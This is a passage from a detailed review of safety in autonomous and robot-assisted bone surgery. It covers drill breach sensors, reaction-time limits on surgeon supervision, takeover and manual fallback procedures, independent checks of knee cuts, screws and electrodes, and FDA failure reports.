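The software averages the signal between 2 and 5 mm deep to get a baseline for that bone. It stops the drill if the signal exceeds 2.4 times the baseline, or if it climbs by more than 230 millivolts within the last 2 mm of drilling. The software keeps the first limit between 150 and 500 millivolts. If the baseline is 100 millivolts, for example, the drill stops at 240. If blood in the hole raises the baseline to 300, the calculated limit is 720, but the software uses 500 so that it doesn't miss a real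 breach.

The robot stopped before perforating the canal in all 51 drillings. On average, it stopped when the canal wall bulged inwards by 0.7 mm, and the stopping points ranged from 0.9 mm short of the canal's edge to a bulge of 1.4 mm. On the usual scale for pedicle screws, six drillings were grade A (entirely inside the bone) and 45 were grade B (a breach of less than 2 mm). The study's statement that the method prevented every breach is therefore true only if "breach" means a hole through the wall.

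Zero failures in 51 drillings is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 5.7%. The team also excluded drillings that strayed too far from the intended path, so the result shows only how well the sensor works when the drill stays close to that path.

The study can't provide a useful false-alarm rate. The team aimed every path at the spinal canal to imitate a surgeon's mistake, so any alarm would eventually have been right. No alarm came more than 0.9 mm early, which is encouraging. But most drilling in patients follows a good path, and the study doesn't show how often the robot would stop on those paths. If 5% of paths were heading for the canal and the sensor wrongly stopped 5% of the others, about half of all alarms would be false, and surgeons might start to override them.

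Earlier tests of the same technology also had perfect scores. *Automatic Spinal Canal Breach Detection During Pedicle Screw Placement* reports 24 successes in 24 drillings, after the team had collected data from 80 other pig pedicles. SpineGuard (2023) announced 50 successes out of 50 in pig vertebrae from a butcher and called it "an indisputable result". In that test, success meant stopping within 2 mm of the bone's edge, on either side. Three of the five researchers on the 2026 study work for SpineGuard, so independent tests would be more persuasive, ideally in human bone and with many correct paths as well as bad ones.

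Whether the robot stops in time depends on the drill's speed as well as on detection. The sensor takes a reading every 40 milliseconds. The study allowed the drill to descend at up to 50 mm/s, at which it would travel 2 mm between readings and use up the whole margin. The bit turned only 30 times a minute, so the drill probably descended far more slowly than the limit. A hospital would need to know how fast the drill can advance and still stop in time.

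These sensors are useful because they don't depend on registration. If the software has matched the scan to the wrong position, a motion boundary will be wrong too, but the sensor can still detect conductive fluid near the tip. However, it can't show whether the drill is in the right vertebra, and it gives no warning until the drill is almost out of the bone.

### Rehearsing the motion

A digital twin is a detailed virtual copy of the robot and the patient's anatomy. The surgeon could watch the planned movement on the twin before the robot moves, then compare the twin with the real robot during the operation. Cho and colleagues discuss this as a possibility but don't cite a trial in which it prevented an error.

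A preview is well suited to finding problems with the movement itself, such as the arm hitting the table or a retractor, the arm blocking the camera, or cuts being made in the wrong order. It can't reveal a bad registration if the virtual patient is positioned using the same registration, and it won't show a drill slipping unless the simulation models slipping.

Augmented reality can overlay the preview on the patient. Cho and colleagues describe a system by Vörös and colleagues in which the surgeon sees the planned screw path, adjusts it and controls the robot through the same display. Chen and colleagues combined such a display with force feedback and a model of where the surgeon was looking. The surgeon and robot drilled pedicles better together than when either had full control. This supports sharing the work, but the system combined several aids, so it's hard to know how much the display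 contributed.

A simpler rehearsal uses the real arm and the real patient instead of a virtual copy, so a large registration error may be obvious. The surgeon can pull the drill back a few centimetres, run the arm through its approach in the air and watch whether the tool points at the right part of the bone.

### Slowing down when confidence falls

A boundary lets the robot move anywhere inside it, whether the measurements are good or poor. In confidence-based control, the robot also estimates how reliable its information is. It works normally while confidence is high, slows or requests approval as confidence drops, and hands the task back to the surgeon if confidence falls below a set level.

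The best evidence comes from soft-tissue surgery. Cho and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Saeidi and colleagues of the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), an experimental system that shifted control between operator and robot according to confidence. This reduced the operator's working time compared with purely manual control, while maintaining safety. In 2021 Kam and colleagues used a similar method for a robot that stitches the top of the vagina closed after removal of the womb.

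The idea may work less well for cutting bone than for stitching. Soft tissue shifts and stretches in view of the camera, so a robot can often detect that its information has become less reliable. The worst errors in bone surgery may produce no such sign. If a marker turns on its pin, the camera still has a clear view of it, so the robot's measured confidence stays high while the drill goes to the wrong place. The surgeon also can't put back bone that has been cut away, whereas a bad stitch can be removed and redone.

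A robot that operates on bone would therefore need to base its confidence on independent evidence, such as a second marker, the force on the drill or the bone's conductivity. Disagreement between these sources would be a good reason to slow down. For instance, if the plan shows spongy bone but the drill meets hard resistance, the robot could stop without working out which is wrong. Cho and colleagues suggest that worsening registration should automatically change how the robot moves and how much the surgeon can rely on its recommendations.

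Handing back control also takes time, because the surgeon has to realise what has happened before acting. It is therefore safer for the robot to stop before handing over. A moving drill may be only a millimetre or two from causing harm, and stopping it in the bone usually gives the team time to think.

### Tests before the tool touches bone

The surgeon can check most of these protections in a few minutes, with the saw or drill switched off:

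1. Touch a sharp bony landmark with the tip of the actual tool, if it is safe to do so, and compare the screen. A separate pointer can confirm the registration but won't reveal a bent or badly calibrated drill.
2. Move the tool slowly against the boundary from several directions and into at least one corner. It should resist every time and let go when the surgeon pulls back.
3. Compare the place where it resists with the visible anatomy. A boundary that feels firm but lies 3 mm from the planned edge is a registration problem.
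4. Cover a tracking marker briefly. The arm should stop or clearly warn the team.
5. Release the pedal or trigger while the arm is moving in the air, and check how far it travels before it stops.
6. Run the approach with the tool pulled back, watching for the table, retractors and the patient's skin.

If the robot uses a drill, the surgeon should also spin the bit in the air to see whether it wobbles, check the slope of the bone at the entry point and make sure muscle isn't pressing on the guide tube. If the drill has a conductivity sensor, the reading should jump when the tip is dipped in sterile salt water.

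None of these tests puts the arm under the load of real drilling, and the error in the neck experiment appeared only after contact. To catch such an error while the hole is still easy to abandon, the surgeon can stop after the first millimetre or two, lift the drill out and check that the notch is at the planned entry point.

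## Supervising a robot that cuts on its own, and taking over

After these tests, a surgeon who starts an autonomous cut does little by hand until it ends. Few surgeons work this way yet. *Robot-assisted spinal surgery* describes autonomous steps in the spine as still narrow and supervised, such as the ORTHBOT robot's placement of thin guide wires. A research robot has also cut away part of the vertebral arch in cadavers. In the knee, TSolution One already mills bone while the surgeon watches.

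*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) predicts that surgeons will increasingly supervise and coordinate. All the patients in *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot did the work. But a surgeon in the room can protect the patient only by noticing a fault, working out what it means and acting before the tool does harm.

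### Watching instead of feeling

A surgeon using a handheld drill feels the bone give way and stops pushing with the same hand. A surgeon watching a robot has to see or hear the change, then press a button or release a pedal. Much of the tool is hidden inside the bone, and the picture on the screen will still look right even if a marker has moved and made it inaccurate.

A person holding the controls can still miss a fault. In an aviation experiment, people noticed ice building up on the aircraft marginally sooner when they flew by hand than when they used automation, but they were no quicker to notice an engine failure. Some people flying by hand noticed the problem late, apparently because they had been correcting for it without realising. A surgeon might do the same by leaning slightly against a drill that keeps drifting to one side.

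During automated flight, people most often discovered ice on the aircraft because the control column moved. A similar cue would probably work in surgery, where the surgeon could hold a handle that moves and resists as the drill does. The detection times from flying don't apply to surgery, because ice usually builds up much more slowly than a drill crosses a pedicle.

### How far the drill travels before it stops

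If a tool advances at speed *v*, the surgeon takes a time *t*ᵣ to react and the robot takes a time *t*ₛ to stop, the tool travels

distance = *v* × (*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ)

Suppose, for illustration, that a drill advances at 2 mm per second, the surgeon takes 1 second to react and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to stop. The drill would travel 2.2 mm (2 × 1.1) after the first sign of trouble. If there were only 1 mm to spare, the drill would have to advance at less than about 0.9 mm per second (1 ÷ 1.1) for the surgeon to stop it in time. At higher speeds, it would need a safeguard that reacts faster than a person, such as a motion boundary or a breach sensor.

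One second is a realistic reaction time for a simple signal. At a hospital in Leipzig, 14 medical students and newly qualified doctors milled artificial bone from behind the ear of a model skull and pressed a foot pedal whenever they heard a tone. They took an average of 0.63 seconds to respond when they had nothing else to do, 1.04 seconds while milling by hand, and 1.15 seconds while milling with a navigation system that stopped the tool automatically near protected structures.

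The table applies these times to the same drill, again allowing 0.1 seconds for the robot to stop. The last row is an assumption.

| What the surgeon reacts to | Reaction time | Travel at 2 mm/s | Highest safe speed with 1 mm to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tone, with nothing else to do | 0.63 s | 1.5 mm | 1.4 mm/s |
| A tone, while milling by hand | 1.04 s | 2.3 mm | 0.9 mm/s |
| A tone, while milling with automatic stops | 1.15 s | 2.5 mm | 0.8 mm/s |
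| An unclear sign that takes 2 s longer to interpret | 3.15 s | 6.5 mm | 0.3 mm/s |

The participants knew to expect a tone and what to do when they heard it. A slight change in the sound of a drill is much more ambiguous, so the last row may be closer to a real fault. The measured times are also averages, and a safe speed has to allow for slower responses. If a marker has turned on its pin and nothing looks or sounds wrong, the surgeon has nothing to react to.

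Slowing a drill adds little time. A hole 30 mm deep takes 15 seconds at 2 mm per second and about 33 seconds at 0.9 mm per second, so drilling for eight screws would take less than two and a half minutes longer. The robot could save some of that time by slowing only where the bone is narrow. But a saw advancing at 10 mm per second would travel 11 mm in 1.1 seconds, so a watching surgeon can't be the last protection for the vessels behind the knee.

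If the surgeon must hold down a pedal to keep the robot moving, they can stop it by lifting their foot, which is faster than reaching for a stop button. The robot also stops if the surgeon walks away. But a pressed pedal doesn't show that the surgeon is paying attention, because people can easily keep a foot on a pedal while looking at something else.

### Trust and attention

Bahner-Heyne, Roettger and colleagues (2009), in *Automation in Surgery*, distinguish two effects of trusting a machine too much. Complacency means monitoring the machine too little and so missing its failures. A complacent surgeon might skip the checkpoint before a cut. Automation bias, as they use the term, means following the machine's information even when other evidence contradicts it. A surgeon with this bias might see the blade in the wrong place and still trust the screen.

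Cho and colleagues also use the engineer Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which covers perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. For a surgeon watching a saw, this means seeing where the blade is, realising that it is 2 mm too deep and foreseeing that the next pass will reach a ligament. They argue that surgeons need to match their trust to the machine's abilities and stay aware of what it is doing, citing Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 work on complacency and bias and a 2017 paper by Endsley on automation. Much of the research behind this argument comes from outside surgery.

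*Image-guided navigation* (Manzey, Röttger and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey of surgeons about the navigation systems they used. Bahner-Heyne and colleagues report what appears to be the same survey, with answers from 213 surgeons at 94 German hospitals. About 81% said they repeatedly checked the system during long operations, and all but seven surgeons (97%) said they checked it before a particularly critical step. Fifteen (7%) said they would follow the system if it conflicted with their own judgement.

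The surgeons were also very confident that they would quickly notice a malfunction, and fewer than 5% expressed doubts. The survey can't show whether they were right, because surgeons can't report faults they never noticed. Heads of department chose who received the questionnaire, and people tend to describe their own habits generously, so the true share who skip checks could be higher. These systems only displayed the position of an instrument, so a surgeon who skipped a check was still holding the instrument and might feel that something was wrong.

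In the Leipzig experiment, researchers measured awareness directly by interrupting each operation and asking participants how close the tool was to six structures, which steps they had completed, what was unusual about the anatomy and how much time they still needed. Participants correctly answered an average of 1.0 of 3 questions about the anatomy with the automatic stops and 1.64 without them. The other three measures showed no clear difference. This is weak evidence that a protective system makes people pay less attention to the anatomy, and it comes from beginners.

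Three of the 14 participants cut into a large vein without the system, and none injured a protected structure with it. This difference is encouraging but could be due to chance. The system often stopped the tool for harmless reasons, such as a blocked camera, and participants had to look up from the microscope each time to find out why. The operation took 100 minutes with the system and 64 without it, and participants reported much more frustration when using it. False stops can therefore leave a supervisor with less attention for real faults.

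Research on driving helps distinguish a quick response from a competent one. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better situation awareness looked up and pressed the control switch sooner when the car asked them to take over. How long they needed to take conscious control depended more on their spare mental capacity. This probably applies to surgeons too, since a surgeon who is also teaching a trainee or discussing blood loss has less capacity left to respond to an alarm. The times measured in drivers don't apply to surgery, because a car on a motorway has to be steered throughout the takeover, while a drill can usually stop where it is.

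*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* comes closer to surgery in its equipment. Fifteen licensed drivers used the console of a da Vinci surgical robot to take over a simulated car, with both true and false alarms. The task was still driving, so the experiment is more useful as a method than as evidence about surgeons. Researchers could use its mix of true and false alarms, and its questions during pauses, in a simulated bone operation.

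Experience with a robot may also make people slower to intervene. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared people with different levels of expertise as they supervised a mobile robot that ran into trouble. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot being stuck near a wall, while experienced users gave it more time to recover because they were familiar with it. Waiting is sensible when a robot is only stuck but could be harmful when it is sawing in a patient's knee, so experienced surgeons may benefit from fixed rules for stopping as much as beginners do.

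Routine work gives surgeons little practice at catching faults. If a serious fault occurs in one operation in 1,000 and a surgeon performs 150 a year, that surgeon will see one about every seven years. Telling surgeons to stay vigilant is unlikely to make up for this lack of practice. Rehearsals with deliberate faults would give them more practice, and short autonomous steps would demand less sustained attention.

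### Linking the robot's help to the surgeon's gaze

Another approach lets the robot drill only while the surgeon is looking. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human–Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement*, built an experimental system in which the surgeon wears an augmented reality headset and holds a motorised handle. The headset shows an enlarged, see-through vertebra with the planned path and the drill. The handle controls the drill's depth and lets the surgeon feel the drilling force.

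The headset also tracks the surgeon's eyes. The software calculates an attention level *α*, which is the share of the last 2 seconds that the surgeon spent looking steadily at the vertebra, drill or path. It then sets the robot's share of the control, *w*:

- If *α* is below 0.1, *w* is 0 and the drill advances only if the surgeon pushes.
- If *α* is between 0.1 and 0.9, *w* = (*α* − 0.1) / 0.8.
- If *α* is above 0.9, *w* is 1 and the robot drills at a set speed of 1 mm per second.

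If the surgeon has looked at the drill for half of the last 2 seconds, *α* is 0.5. *w* is then also 0.5, and the robot advances at half speed unless the surgeon adds force. The robot holds the drill firmly on its planned axis at every value of *w*.

Handing control to a surgeon who isn't paying attention works here because the drill stays still unless someone pushes it, and the surgeon has to look back at the task to regain the robot's help. The same rule would be dangerous in a car, which can keep moving when nobody is controlling it.

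Three participants drilled holes 30 mm deep in synthetic bone under robot control, human control and shared control, in random order. During each run, they had to do mental arithmetic on another screen for 20 seconds. Shared control did best on both physical effort and safety, which was measured by how much the drill moved during the distraction. At the set speed, a robot working alone could advance 20 mm in those 20 seconds.

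The result is promising, but three people are too few to show that the new system is generally "better than human or robot alone", and the published text gives no statistical tests. The measure of safety also favours the new system, because the software is designed to stop the drill when the user looks away. The paper doesn't report how accurate the holes were or whether anyone caught a faulty plan.

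The system also takes time to respond. If a surgeon suddenly looks away, *α* takes 0.2 seconds to fall to 0.9 and another 1.6 seconds to fall to 0.1. At the set speed, the drill advances 0.2 mm in the first interval and 0.8 mm in the second. The total of 1 mm is all the room in the earlier example, and the software's additional smoothing would delay the stop further. A shorter time window would reduce the delay, but the drill would then stop more often when the surgeon glanced away.

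A surgeon can also look at a drill without noticing that it is in the wrong place. An eye tracker can detect that the surgeon has turned to another screen, but it would record a surgeon staring at a convincing picture based on a bad registration as fully attentive. The gaze rule is therefore a reasonable defence against distraction but does little against automation bias.

### Deciding when to stop and who takes over

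Surgeons can decide for themselves when to intervene, or the robot can request help when its software detects high uncertainty. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that leaving the decision to surgeons requires them to monitor the robot constantly and predict accurately what it will do next. The paper tests requests for help on a real surgical robot handling soft tissue. For bone, it makes sense to use both methods, because the software may detect a noisy signal before a person does but miss a wrong plan that a person would question.

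Before the cut begins, the team should agree on the reasons for stopping. Good reasons include a lost marker, a failed checkpoint, movement of the patient, unexpected bleeding, a change in the sound of the tool, and any visible difference between the bone and the screen. Anyone in the room should be able to call a stop, and the team can discuss the reason once the tool is still. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* warns that surgeons who see themselves as the only decision-maker can cause catastrophes by ignoring colleagues' concerns.

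Each person also needs a specific job. The surgeon can watch the wound with a foot on the pedal while an assistant watches the tracking display, since nobody can watch both continuously. A nurse can keep the manual instruments ready. In *AR-Supported Supervision of Conditional Autonomous Robots*, Schreiter, Schott and colleagues (2022) worked out a possible sequence for placing pedicle screws with a robot, including the information surgeon and robot would exchange, and built a prototype display with a mock drill. Their work is a plan for future surgery, so it is not evidence that such a display prevents injuries.

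The robot should pause before steps that the surgeon can't undo, such as each bone cut or entry into a pedicle. At each pause, it holds the tool clear of the bone while the surgeon checks a landmark and compares the tool's position with the plan. In a knee replacement with six cuts, a 20-second pause before each would add only two minutes. A pause halfway through a cut is less useful, because the blade hides much of what the surgeon wants to see.

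If something goes wrong during a cut, the team can follow a fixed order:

1. **Stop.** The surgeon releases the pedal or presses the stop button, and someone confirms aloud that both the arm and the blade or drill have stopped.
2. **Withdraw.** The surgeon backs the tool out along the line by which it entered. If the tracking is in doubt, the robot should not choose the way out from its own map of the patient.
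3. **Reassess.** The team looks at the bone, checks for bleeding and tests the checkpoints. An error message that disappears doesn't explain what caused it.
4. **Continue or convert.** The surgeon restarts the robot only after finding and correcting the cause. Otherwise, the surgeon moves the arm away and finishes by hand.

The surgeon shouldn't wait long to withdraw the drill, because a drill left in the spine connects a moving patient to a rigid arm. But if the tip may have damaged a vessel, the surgeon should prepare to control bleeding before pulling the drill out.

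An operator needs time to take over even after the robot has stopped. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an operator took 3–10 seconds, over 20 trials, to go from stopping an industrial robot to controlling it effectively through a motorised handle. A drill that kept advancing at 2 mm per second during that time would travel 6–20 mm. Tightening bolts is a different task from surgery, and a surgeon who switches to an ordinary saw may need longer to set up a guide. The delay still shows that pressing stop and being ready to work are separate events, so a hospital should time each one.

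Experiments with surgical simulators suggest that teams can get faster at resolving robot faults. *Robotic Malfunction Checklist* describes a randomised trial in which 31 trainee and senior surgeons dealt with simulated faults in the da Vinci Xi, a robot for keyhole surgery. Those who used the checklist, which covers the robot's most frequent malfunctions, resolved the third fault 43% faster and reported a lower workload on most measures. The checklist would probably help less with a silent registration error, because nobody would know to use it.

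In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, teams practised responding to a cardiac arrest. The average time before they began chest compressions fell from 58 to 32 seconds over three rounds. Detaching the robot took about 21 seconds with the da Vinci and 41 seconds with another system. Bone robots attach to the patient differently, so these times don't apply directly to them, but any hospital can measure its own by timing practice runs on a plastic knee.

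### Finishing a half-made cut

Finishing a cut by hand after stopping the robot can be difficult, because manual instruments are designed for uncut bone. The guide for the cut across the end of the thigh bone usually measures depth from the bone's surface. Suppose the plan is to remove 8.5 mm and the robot has milled away 5 mm before the surgeon stops it. The correct setting for a guide placed on the remaining bone is then 3.5 mm, because the usual 8.5 mm would bring the total removed to 13.5 mm.

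Resting a guide on the milled bone works only if the robot has milled evenly. If it has removed 5 mm from one side and nothing from the other, a guide that rests on two points 50 mm apart will tilt by almost 6°. The surgeon then needs a guide that takes its angle from something else, such as a rod in the canal of the thigh bone, and has to measure the depth from bone that the robot hasn't touched.

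A surgeon can finish a half-made saw cut more easily if it lies in the right plane, because a handheld saw can follow the existing slot. If the plane is wrong, the slot will tend to steer the new blade along the same path. A 40 mm cut that is 2° off ends 1.4 mm from where it should. If it ends too deep in the shin bone, the surgeon may have to lower the whole surface and use a thicker plastic insert to make up the difference.

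It is best to switch to manual cutting between cuts whenever the fault allows it. Once the cut across the end of the thigh bone is complete and correct, the surgeon can fix an ordinary cutting block to the flat surface and use it to make the other four cuts. A robot that finishes one surface before starting the next gives the surgeon more chances to switch this way than one that mills a little from every surface in turn. Surgeons can ask about the order of the cuts before buying a robot.

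When a surgeon redrills a hole in the spine, the drill tends to slip into the old hole. If that hole points towards the spinal canal, the surgeon may need a different entry point, or may have to leave out the screw and anchor the rod to another vertebra. In the brain, a surgeon can withdraw an electrode and try again, but each new path carries another risk of bleeding.

Before starting, the surgeon can prepare to take over by writing down the manual settings that correspond to the robot's plan. The manual instruments must fit the chosen implant, and the tracking pins should leave room for a manual guide. Surgeons can easily overlook these details when the robot works, but arranging them is hard once the patient is under anaesthetic and the knee is partly cut.

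### Keeping the ability to operate by hand

A manual fallback protects patients only if surgeons still have the skill to operate by hand. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* lists the loss of specialist skills among the possible effects of AI in surgery. Surgeons in the German survey generally did not think navigation would erode their own skills, but they expected it to hold back beginners. Nelson, Kas and colleagues (2025) describe a similar concern that trainees in keyhole surgery who always practise with AI assistance might learn less and come to depend on it.

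A second experiment in Leipzig gives some reason for optimism. Twenty-one medical students practised the ear operation five times, 10 of them by hand and 11 with the system that stopped the tool automatically. All then operated without the system. Nobody injured a protected structure, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The students using the system also held the tool and did all the milling themselves, whereas a trainee watching an autonomous robot gets no practice at cutting.

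The experiment tested learning, so it can't show what happens to an experienced surgeon who rarely operates by hand for ten years. The surgeons' worry about beginners is more serious, because someone who trains entirely with autonomous robots may never learn the manual skills that an experienced surgeon already has.

The usual proposal for preserving surgeons' manual skill is simulation and planned manual operations, which could plausibly work if hospitals schedule them. A surgeon who performs 150 knee replacements a year and does a tenth of them by hand would have 15 manual cases, or more than one a month. Nobody has shown that this is the right number, but a department can plan around it.

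Some patients may object to a manual operation done to keep the surgeon in practice. The objection is weaker for knee surgery, because patients in the large British trial of Mako recovered about equally well with and without the robot. Surgeons should still explain the choice and get the patient's consent. Operating manually on the spine for practice is harder to justify if a hospital's own results show that its robot places screws more accurately.

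Manual cases begin with intact bone, so they also don't give surgeons practice at the hardest part of taking over, which is finishing a cut the robot has started. Hospitals can provide that practice cheaply by repeating an exercise from the team's first training, in which the surgeon abandons the robot partway through a cut on a plastic bone and finishes by hand. Measuring the finished surfaces would show whether the surgeon can still cut accurately, and timing the exercise would show how long a patient would have to wait for the cut to be finished.

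## Checking the result and learning from failures

After the robot has finished a cut or a screw is in place, the surgeon can still correct many errors if someone finds them before the team closes the wound. The most useful checks don't rely on the robot's own registration, because a check that does will repeat any registration error and can make a bad result look perfect.

### Measuring a knee cut

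Knee surgeons usually begin by laying a flat tracked plate on the cut surface. The camera measures where the plate is relative to the marker on the bone, and the software uses the registration to turn this into an angle on the bone model. Suppose the registration has tilted the model by an angle *e*, and the saw has strayed from its planned plane by a further angle *c*. Then

true error of the cut = *e* + *c*

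error shown by the plate = (*e* + *c*) − *e* = *c*

In the earlier example of a shin bone registered 2 mm too high on one side, *e* is about 1.9°. If the saw has followed its path exactly, *c* is zero and the plate shows a perfect cut, even when the measurement is repeated. An X-ray of the whole leg can reveal the tilt because it shows the cut relative to the bone itself.

Zaidi, Goplen and colleagues (2024) compared the plan, the plate and later X-rays for 77 patients who had surgery with ROSA Knee (*High in‐vivo accuracy of a novel robotic‐arm‐assisted system*). On average, the plate differed from the plan by 0.90°, but the X-rays differed from the plan by 1.53° and from the plate by 1.77°. The team suspects that surgeons chose the landmarks for registration inconsistently.

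The evidence for that explanation is mixed. Zaidi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the comparisons, although the 95% ranges for plate and X-ray errors don't overlap for the two angles measured from the front. For the backward slope of the shin bone, the X-rays agreed with the plan slightly better than the plate did. X-rays also have errors, since turning the leg can change a measured angle by 2° or more. But *Accuracy and Outcomes of a Novel Cut-Block Positioning Robotic-Arm Assisted System*, a review of studies of the same robot, found a similar pattern. The forward tilt of the thigh implant was 0.52° from the plan in the check during surgery and 1.87° on later X-rays.

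Some of the difference arises when the surgeon fits the implant, after using the plate. *Simultaneous Evaluation of Bone Cut and Implant Placement Accuracy* reports CT measurements of ten cadaver legs, in which the implants typically sat 0.3–2.0 mm and 0.6–1.9° away from where the cuts should have put them. An uneven layer of cement could cause this error even if the cut were perfect.

A simple independent check is to measure the piece of bone the saw removed and add the thickness of the blade, which turns a strip of bone to dust. In the faulty plan where the bone model was 2 mm too large, the saw removed 6.5 mm instead of 8.5 mm. With a blade 1.3 mm thick, the piece would measure 5.2 mm instead of the expected 7.2 mm. The surgeon has to leave any cartilage out of the measurement, because 2 mm of cartilage would hide the error. Four studies in the review of ROSA Knee measured bone thickness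 this way. At the end of the thigh bone, the average difference from the plan was about half a millimetre.

The tracked plate is more informative when something other than the robot has guided the saw. In *Angle Accuracy of Intramedullary Bone Resection Guides for Total Knee Arthroplasty*, Kane, Cates and Chang (2024) electronically checked the cuts in 1,000 knees where a rod inside the bone had set the guide's angle. Seen from the front, 95.2% of the shin-bone cuts were within 2° of the planned angle, but only 50.3% were within 2° of the planned backward slope. The rod and the electronic check use different references, so if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

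Next, the surgeon fits trial implants, then bends and stresses the knee. This lets the surgeon check the knee by feel, which doesn't depend on registration. The gap sizes on the screen do, because the software calculates them from the tracked markers. In the patient with the deformed thigh bone described earlier, the measured gaps looked equal, and only the trial implant showed that the knee wouldn't straighten. A trial is less likely to reveal small errors of angle, because a knee tilted by 2° can still feel stable.

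Surgeons sometimes recut the bone after seeing the plate's reading, but Zaidi and colleagues don't report how often. A recut can make a good surface worse if the registration is wrong. None of their patients had a complication within three months. With 74 patients completing follow-up, this result is compatible with a true complication rate of up to about 4%, and it gives little information about later repeat operations.

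### Grading a screw

Surgeons usually use CT scans to grade pedicle screws on the Gertzbein-Robbins scale, which measures how far a screw has broken through the bone wall. A grade A screw is entirely inside the pedicle. Grade B is a breach of less than 2 mm, C is 2 mm to less than 4 mm, D is 4 mm to less than 6 mm, and E is 6 mm or more. Most studies count A and B as acceptable.

The scale ignores direction, so a screw 3 mm out on the side away from the spinal canal gets the same grade, C, as a screw 3 mm into the canal. *Comparative analysis of the pedicle screw accuracy, screw revision and loosening rate* covers 1,352 screws placed with a robot, CT navigation or ordinary X-ray guidance. Twenty-five were grade D or E, but only five of the grade E screws had broken through towards the canal. No patient had new nerve damage from a misplaced screw.

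A new scan on the operating table shows the metal and the bone in one picture, so the surgeon can see a breach without relying on the robot's registration. Some navigation systems draw a virtual screw on an earlier scan, based on the tracked position of the screwdriver. That drawing depends on registration, as does the plate on a knee cut. If the registration is 3 mm off, the virtual screw can appear inside the pedicle while the real one is in the canal.

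Nerve monitoring is also independent of the robot. The surgeon passes a small current through the screw while a technician watches for a response in the muscles. Intact bone insulates the nerve, so a response to a weak current suggests that the screw has broken through the bone. The test can miss a breach on the side away from the nerve, and a normal result doesn't show that the screw is well placed.

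The *Study protocol* of the SPINAV trial, which compares navigation methods for the spine, separately counts screws corrected after clinical assessment, after nerve monitoring and after a scan. It also separates accuracy at the first attempt from final accuracy. This distinction is sensible for robots because a team that replaces every bad screw before closing the wound can report excellent final results even if the robot often misplaces them.

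In the study of 1,352 screws, surgeons replaced or repositioned 17 (1.3%) during the operation after seeing a CT scan, and another 22 (1.6%) later. None of the later corrections were in the robot group, where 91.7% of screws were grade A, compared with 80.5% under ordinary X-ray guidance. But better grades don't always mean fewer repeat operations. *A Retrospective Cohort Study Comparing Robot-Assisted and Conventional Fluoroscopy-Guided Pedicle Screw Placement* reports the best grade for about 93% of robotic screws and 79% of conventional ones, but similar revision rates.

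In *The Impact of Image-Guided Screw Placement on Unexpected Return*, Singh, Sylvain and colleagues pooled studies of 91,285 patients and found no statistically significant advantage for robots over freehand surgery in avoiding unexpected returns to the operating room. Navigation modestly reduced these returns. Relatively few patients had robotic surgery, and their conditions differed from those of the other patients, so robots may have an advantage that the analysis couldn't detect.

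### Finding the tip of a brain electrode

After placing an electrode, the team can take a CT or MRI scan and measure how far the tip is from its target. Suppose the tip is 1 mm too far to one side, 0.5 mm too far forward and 2 mm too deep. The total error is

√(1² + 0.5² + 2²) ≈ 2.3 mm

If an electrode is 2 mm too deep and off to the side by 1 mm along one axis and 0.5 mm along the other, its sideways error is √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.1 mm. The surgeon can correct the depth by pulling the electrode back 2 mm, but correcting the sideways error requires a new path through the brain. A report that gives only the total error therefore leaves out what the surgeon most needs to know, which is how much of the error is sideways.

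A CT scan taken after the electrode is placed doesn't depend on the robot's registration, but using it to check the electrode's position may depend on another one. CT shows the metal tip clearly but the target poorly, so software usually matches the new CT to the MRI used for planning. If the brain has sagged since that MRI, the tip can appear to be on target even though the target has moved. An MRI taken after placement can show both the electrode and the brain in their current positions, although the metal distorts the image around the tip.

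An electrode that appears correctly placed on the scan may still not have a good effect. In the NeuroMate study by de Laurentis and colleagues, the team moved about 10% of the electrodes tested because a test current caused side effects. This rate counts only problems found during surgery, so it doesn't measure how many patients later need an electrode replaced.

| Check | Does it depend on the robot's registration? | What it can miss |
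|---|---|---|
| Tracked plate on a knee cut | Yes | A cut that is wrong because the registration is wrong |
| Thickness of the removed bone | No | A cut at the right depth but the wrong angle |
| Trial implant, judged by hand | No | Small errors of angle |
| Gap sizes on the screen | Yes | Errors in the bone model or markers |
| New scan of a pedicle screw | No | Small breaches hidden by glare from the metal |
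| Virtual screw on an earlier scan | Yes | A bent drill or wrong registration |
| Nerve monitoring | No | A breach away from the nerve |
| CT of an electrode matched to the earlier MRI | No, but it needs a new match between scans | Movement of the brain since the MRI |

### What failure reports show

Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain device problems to the FDA, and surgeons and patients can report them too. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, each report covers a suspected problem and includes a short description and any comments or follow-up from the manufacturer.

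*Adverse Events Associated With Robotic-Assisted Joint Arthroplasty* (2022), an early analysis by Pagani and colleagues, covers 263 reports about robots for joint replacement. The most common problem in total knee replacement was unexpected movement of the robot's arm (59 of 204 events). In hip replacement, the most common problem was that a registration checkpoint, the pin surgeons use to verify tracking, was left in the patient (19 of 44). To prevent this, the team adds checkpoints and bone pins to the list of instruments it counts before closing.

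Surgeons finished by hand in 31 cases, and 99 reports described delays, which averaged 20 minutes. There were 68 injuries, seven of which needed further surgery. Pagani and colleagues conclude that serious complications seem to have more to do with surgical technique than with the technology. That may be true of a forgotten pin, but it is hard to establish from short reports, especially since the most common problem in knee operations was unexpected movement of the robot's arm.

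In *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, Kirchner, Kim and colleagues (2022) classified 265 events reported between August 2017 and November 2021.

| Type of event | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced screws | 163 | 61.5% |
| Inaccuracy found before placing a screw | 58 | 21.9% |
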